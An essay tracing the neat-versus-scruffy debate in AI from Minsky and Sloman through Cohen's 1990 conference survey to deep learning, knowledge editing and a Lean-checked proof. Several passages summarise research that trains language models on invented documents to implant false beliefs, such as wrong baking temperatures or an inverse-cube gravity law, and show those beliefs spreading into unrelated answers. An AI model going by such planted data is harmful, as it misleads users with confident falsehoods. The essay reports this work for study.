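Minsky reached a similar conclusion from the scruffy side. When students in the 1960s and 1970s asked him which representation was best, he usually said that the field needed more research. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, answered that hard problems need several representations, because each works well in some areas and badly in others, and because a system with only one cannot recover when that one fails.

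Minsky thought that hearing "Mary gave Jack the book" sets off many representations at once, including a picture of the scene, the feel of handing something over, a script for giving, and assumptions about why Mary did it. If one line of thought gets stuck, another may be able to continue. Some part of the mind must manage these processes, and Minsky expected the managers to work from summaries, because the internal details of the specialized processes would overwhelm them.

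Sloman also wanted to complement each formally neat representation with some "scruffier" machinery that connects knowledge with its uses. This machinery is scruffy only in that it is special-purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape may be equally good to sit in, but one may be harder to carry upstairs. A description of their shape doesn't show this difference, so a system also needs to classify things by what they are good for.

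Sloman favors having several methods because each suits a different task. Minsky's argument about recovery adds a reason that would apply even if one method were the best for every task, as long as that method sometimes failed. But a backup helps only if it fails in different cases from the main method and something detects the main method's failure. Minsky's evidence was mostly about the weaknesses of AI systems in 1990, so it supports a claim about those systems better than a claim about every possible mind.

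The two men brought their ideas together at a meeting of twenty people, including Schank, on the Caribbean island of St. Thomas in April 2002. In their report on the meeting, *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, Minsky, Singh and Sloman said they were convinced that no single technique would ever be best. They wanted machines to combine several ways of representing knowledge, making inferences and learning.

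At the meeting Minsky offered a rough guide to choosing between methods, based on how many causes a problem has and how large their effects are. Statistical methods suit problems with many small causes, such as deciding from thousands of pixels whether part of an image is skin or cloud. Logic suits problems with a few delicately arranged causes, such as checking a program that one wrong bit could ruin. Reasoning from past cases suits problems in between, which may include much of social life. The guide was only a first draft, and the three authors admitted that many techniques had worked on problems it didn't match them with, as statistics had in analysing the grammar of sentences. But a designer could test and improve the guide, and a controller inside the machine could use it to choose a method.

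Other researchers wanted similar guidance. In the 1980s Reichgelt and van Harmelen, in *Criteria for Choosing Representation Languages and Control Regimes for Expert Systems*, concluded that builders of expert systems needed both a variety of formalisms and guidelines for choosing among them according to task and subject. They had not yet systematically matched their criteria to particular formalisms. Even McCarthy joined Minsky, Sloman and seven others in a 2002 paper, *An Architecture of Diversity for Commonsense Reasoning*, that proposed an architecture of diverse parts. According to Storry's (2007) summary, they thought commonsense reasoning too hard for any single AI technique.

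### Could one method do every job?

Hayes had written in 1969 that "generality is all-important" for a robot, because it would lack powerful methods tailored to each problem. Sloman replied in 1971 that this depends on the robot, and that people and other animals manage without complete generality. After his concession in 1975, however, he could not claim that a single formalism could not do the work. His remaining claim is about efficiency and organisation. A designer who writes the whole robot in logic still has to decide which sentences should work like a map and which procedures should use them that way.

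A single learning method is a harder case, because the designer might not have to make those decisions at all. Minsky granted that building one huge network and letting it learn everything was possible in principle, since evolution had produced the human brain through one great search, but that search took a billion years and an enormous number of lives. His objection was practical, and it fails if someone finds a much faster way to learn than evolution did. Sloman (1978) instead held, in notes from 2015 to 2019 in the online edition of *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, that the successes of deep learning were "narrowly bounded by the data used", whereas people can extrapolate from theories. He wrote this before the success of today's large trained networks.

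The objection is also compatible with a mixed mind. Minsky thought that evolution, a single search process, had produced a brain with many specialised parts. A learning method could similarly produce a network with different representations for different jobs. That would support Sloman's view of what minds need, but it would make his method of design less important, because nobody would have chosen the parts.

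### Would the same reasoning justify any design?

A designer who wants to include a mechanism can always add a requirement that calls for it. Human abilities are so varied that almost any box in a diagram of the mind will match some requirement. Minsky made this worry more pressing at St. Thomas. When someone asked whether his architecture needed so many reflective layers, he replied that current theories explained too little, so researchers should add parts now and simplify later. Two other participants, Ashwin Ram and Larry Birnbaum, complained that it was still unclear what the components would be.

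Sloman conceded much of this in 2008, when he wrote that theories of how minds monitor themselves seemed "very unconstrained". He suggested that an adequate theory should explain how people with the same architecture can reach opposite views about consciousness or free will. This test is ingenious, but it would probably rule out few theories, because many different architectures could produce people who disagree about philosophy.

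After the St. Thomas meeting, he made the more useful proposal of specifying abilities as a series of increasingly difficult scenes. In the first, a person climbs a ladder and fetches a box from a high shelf. In later ones, the ladder is in the wrong place, or the person has to build one from rails and rungs. In one of the hardest, the rungs are loose, and the person refuses to climb and can explain why. The system must also cope with variations in each scene.

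Scenes like these make it harder to justify a part by inventing a vague need for it. A builder can remove meta-management and see which scenes the system then fails, or compare the system with a simpler design. If the simpler design passes the same scenes, those scenes don't justify the extra part. Passing them would not prove that people have the same architecture, since different designs can produce the same behaviour.

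### What was built

Sloman's group at Birmingham began using the SimAgent software toolkit in about 1994. It lets researchers combine reactive, deliberative and meta-management processes and give each its own working memory. The group designed it for exploring many architectures, so its success as a toolkit is not evidence for any particular one.

Catriona Kennedy, a doctoral student there, built a more specific test of mutual monitoring. Several monitors in Kennedy's program watch a computer system for intrusion and also watch one another. After training, each can detect abnormal behaviour in the system, another monitor or itself, and repair it by restoring the original code. An intruder must therefore disable all the monitors at once to avoid detection. The program shows that meta-management can do a definite job for a stated reason, though guarding software is a much narrower task than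 running a human-like mind.

Sloman's design for a complete mind remained unimplemented. In 1996 he admitted that he had not given examples of complete working architectures, and that his group's implementations lagged "far behind the speculation". *The Architecture of Brain and Mind*, from around 2004, sets out a British proposal, which Sloman coordinated, to combine brain-like processes with high-level thinking in a working robot. In 2008 he still called the diagram of H-CogAff, his architecture for a human-like mind, a "sketchy representation".

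## Has later AI turned out neat or scruffy?

Later AI has turned out to be both neat and scruffy, in different parts of the same systems. In 1990, when Sloman's chapter appeared, most researchers still worked in one style or the other. Paul Cohen of the University of Massachusetts measured the split in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1991), which classified 150 of the 160 papers from the 1990 AAAI conference (AAAI-90). One person read them all and left out the ten he did not understand or could not fit into the scheme.

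### Two kinds of paper

For each paper, the reader noted what the researchers set out to do, such as defining a formal model, proving theorems, presenting an algorithm or building a system. He also noted how they tried to convince others that they had succeeded. Cohen called the 104 papers about models or algorithms "model-centered" and the 37 about whole systems "system-centered". Only eight other papers covered both, and one covered neither.

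Cohen proposed four hypotheses:

- Two methodologies dominate AI research, and people had associated them with the neat and scruffy styles.
- Neither is enough by itself for designing and analysing AI systems.
- Many of the field's familiar faults, such as untested programs and missing predictions, come from using only one of them.
- A methodology that merges the two would avoid those faults.

The counts support the first hypothesis well. Among the model-centered papers, 76 per cent gave either no example or only an abstract puzzle, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Among the rest, 84 per cent used a natural task or a simulation of one. The hypothesis about causes has weaker support, because Cohen showed only that the faults were common where researchers used one methodology and rarer where they used both. Nobody had tested whether a second reader would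 classify the papers the same way.

The model-centered researchers resemble the neats fairly closely, since 79 per cent of their papers analysed what they presented, against 43 per cent of the system-centered papers. The system-centered researchers resemble the scruffies less. Scruffies are supposed to judge a program by whether it works, but 41 per cent of the system-centered papers described only a single example. Even among those that described repeated trials, only 36 per cent demonstrated the system's performance, compared with 91 per cent of the model-centered papers with repeated trials.

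Cohen also criticised the neats for favouring worst-case complexity analysis, which reveals little about how a program will usually perform. One paper at the conference reported that its algorithm took exponential time in the worst case but "often gives good results". Cohen's criticism applies equally to Sloman's premises about intractability.

Cohen wanted researchers to predict a system's behaviour from a model and then run experiments. His own group had done this with Phoenix, in which simulated bulldozers fight simulated forest fires. Their model predicted that Phoenix would work most efficiently if it dealt with problems in a certain order, but in one of four conditions that order was very inefficient. They traced the failure to a design assumption that the program did not meet. Cohen concluded that they should change the program, since changing the model would only have formally described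 a bad design.

### A victory and a resurgence

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described a change in how the field worked. Their main example was speech recognition, where researchers had replaced fragile, ad hoc programs with hidden Markov models, which treat recorded sound as evidence about a hidden sequence of speech units. These models had a rigorous mathematical basis and learned from large collections of real speech. In a footnote, Russell and Norvig reported that some people called the change "a victory of the neats". They thought both neat and scruffy approaches were important, and they left open whether a new scruffy idea would upset the field again.

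In the 2020 edition they wrote instead that the emphasis on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "may represent a resurgence of the scruffies". The two judgments are closer than they sound, because in both the earlier methods and deep learning, the mathematics described how to learn from data and the content came from the data. The earlier victory was not one for McCarthy's kind of neatness, since nobody had written down axioms for speech. Deep learning looked scruffier because researchers understood less about why it worked.

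Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht made that complaint in 2017, in a lecture at the leading conference on neural networks. They compared machine learning to alchemy, and Rahimi said that systems which govern healthcare should rest on rigorous knowledge. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that engineers usually build things that work before theorists can explain them, as they did with the telescope and the steam engine. Matt Ginsberg had made a similar comparison to Cohen in 1990. Defending the theorists, he said that building AI systems was like medieval chemistry, in which nobody could turn lead into gold until somebody invented nuclear physics. LeCun's argument is the stronger one about research, since deep learning succeeded before anyone had a full theory of it, but his examples don't show that a trained network is orderly inside.

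### A neat rule and a scruffy network

In the 1996 thread by Engelson and colleagues, Sloman wrote that the revival of neural networks in the 1980s had given the old contrast between neat and scruffy "a strange twist". Researchers designed the networks with a lot of neat mathematics, but the networks' behaviour on difficult problems turned out to be "pretty scruffy and hard to understand".

The neat part is the training rule. A network contains a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, written $\theta$, and a formula called the loss, $L(\theta)$, measures how badly it predicts its training data. In the simplest version of the rule, each step changes the weights to

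$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If a weight is 0.50, its rate is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Mathematicians can prove that for a smooth loss and a small enough step, this lowers the loss until the rates reach zero. The proof doesn't tell anyone whether the network's answers will agree with one another.

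The trained network is harder to classify. People call it scruffy partly because nobody can read its billions of weights, but those weights could in principle store facts in a highly ordered form that nobody has yet deciphered.

The software and data around the network often contain patches. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented documents to make it accept false facts. Without further precautions, the model tended to bring up those facts in answers to unrelated questions. To address this, the team put a tag at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. These fixes are sensible, but nobody could have derived them from the training rule.

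### Changing one fact

Researchers can test a network for disorder by changing one fact in it and checking whether the conclusions that follow from that fact change too. Unlike a robot with truth maintenance, a language model has no list of which conclusions depend on which facts.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran this test on three models with seven or eight billion weights, which is small by current standards. Shi trained each model on a sentence stating a new fact and six paraphrases of it, then asked a question whose answer followed from that fact. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. If the new fact were that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, for example, the question might be who is head of state of her country.

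The models could repeat the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time, and before the change they already knew 86 to 91 per cent of the second facts, such as who was Japan's head of state. If they had combined the two reliably, they should have answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. On 213 questions of this kind, they managed 30 per cent. Some of the difficulty was there before the change, because the models also struggled to combine facts they had learned in their original training:

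| Model | Correct with original facts | Correct after ordinary training on the new fact | Correct after Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

Shi then looked for the cause inside the network. In its middle layers, a model begins to use the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" to look up the second fact. Ordinary training had not moved the model's internal pattern for that phrase any closer to its pattern for the new country. When Shi replaced the phrase's pattern with the one the model produces on reading "This is about Japan", many of the answers became correct. Shi's method therefore trains the model to produce that pattern for the phrase.

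This resembles Sloman's problem but is not an instance of it. He was describing cached conclusions, whereas a language model may not have stored any conclusion about the woman's head of state. It may work out the answer when asked, and get it wrong because the new fact never reaches the part of the calculation that depends on it. Shi's results favour this explanation. In both cases, correcting a fact in one place leaves its consequences uncorrected elsewhere, but the remedy is different because the language model may have no old conclusion to find and delete.

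Updating a model can also damage its knowledge of facts that should have stayed the same. In Shi's experiment, ordinary training made the models forget 58 to 74 per cent of the facts of the same type that they had known, such as other people's citizenship. With the improved method, they still forgot 34 to 54 per cent. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested larger models, with up to 31 billion weights. They taught each model falsehoods, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and then retested it on facts up to five links away in a graph of 432,562 facts. The models now got wrong about 36 per cent of the connected facts they had got right before. Some of those changes may have followed reasonably from the falsehood, but the graph connects facts merely because they mention the same person, place or thing.

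Methods that target particular weights have the same two problems. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five of them on GPT-J, an older model. On average, the methods changed 63 per cent of the related facts that should have changed and 65 per cent of those that should have stayed the same.

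Slocum and colleagues had more success with much more training. They trained a model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 invented documents about a world in which, for instance, bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the false temperature in code for a smart oven, and the belief also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. However, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. This inconsistency is a clear case of scruffiness in a trained network.

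The experimenters made consistency harder by teaching the models things that aren't true. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models that recalled a new "fact" while reasoning, labelled it fictional and went back to what they knew before. One such "fact" was that the official language of Japan is Swedish. A model that rejects this fails the test, but it has also chosen well which of two conflicting beliefs to give up.

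Sloman's argument applies more directly to AI agents that save notes and plans as they work. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) connects belief revision in language models with older research on truth maintenance, and notes that an agent that revises a belief may also have to update the goals, plans and actions based on it. Those are stored conclusions in Sloman's sense. The agent could record its reasons for them, though this would take the usual extra time.

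### A tidy check on an untidy proof

Some of the software that people use with language models is as neat as anything McCarthy wanted. One example is Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on November 25. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the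 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his computer checks confirmed both versions.

In the 1996 thread, Sloman recalled that philosophers had been contrasting "perspicuous" proofs with messy ones since the 1950s or earlier. Nobody could take in the proof's 17 million lines as a whole, but a checker can compare each step with fixed rules. The proof supplies the steps, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. Finding a contradiction in a large store of beliefs is so hard because it requires searching.

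The check establishes that the theorem is true, but not how Claude found the proof, whether its other beliefs are consistent, or whether its next answer will be right. Proving a theorem also avoids most of the pressures Sloman described, because the axioms don't change and the work isn't urgent in the way that delivering medicines is.

### Does AI still need a designed mixture?

Luc Beaudoin, a cognitive scientist whose doctorate Sloman supervised, has applied Sloman's framework to current AI. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, written under the name luccogzest, he argues that no single mechanism, whether language modelling, planning or logical inference, can explain a human-like agent. He treats invented facts, brittle plans and overconfidence as clues to which parts a system lacks. He also thinks human thought is often messy because urgent matters keep interrupting it,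 and that a good theory has to explain this.

Beaudoin's main example concerns goals. He distinguishes breaking a task into smaller goals, which current AI agents can do, from producing a new goal that doesn't serve the task. A household robot that is vacuuming when its owner collapses should stop and call for help, which is not a step in vacuuming. In a second essay, *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* (luccogzest), he compares humans, great apes and current AI on features such as working memory and control over one's own thinking. He gives each a star rating, but describes the ratings as approximate judgments rather than measurements. They are useful as a list of things to test, but they can't show that a network lacks a process just because its designers didn't build a separate part for it.

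Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued against designed mixtures in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, he argued, but methods that simply use more computing power do better in the long run. Large language models are good evidence for this. One training method has produced systems that translate, write software and explain scientific papers, and Beaudoin himself grants that their success surprised many researchers.

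The experiments on changing facts partly support both sides. Slocum and colleagues got false beliefs to spread by training on a large and varied set of documents, while precise edits to the weights failed, as Sutton would expect. Shi's smaller models, however, still scored about 30 per cent after training on extra practice questions, which another AI had written to teach them to reason with each new fact. Working out where the network needed the fact and training that part directly raised the score.

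*EngramEdit* (2026) goes further towards a designed mixture. It updates facts in a memory that the network consults, so the facts and the reasoning are partly separate. After changes from 3,000 test cases, and with the model allowed to reason step by step, this method was nearly three times as accurate as its best rival on questions that combined several facts. This result is a good reason to include the memory in that kind of system, though a later network might learn to do the same job without it.
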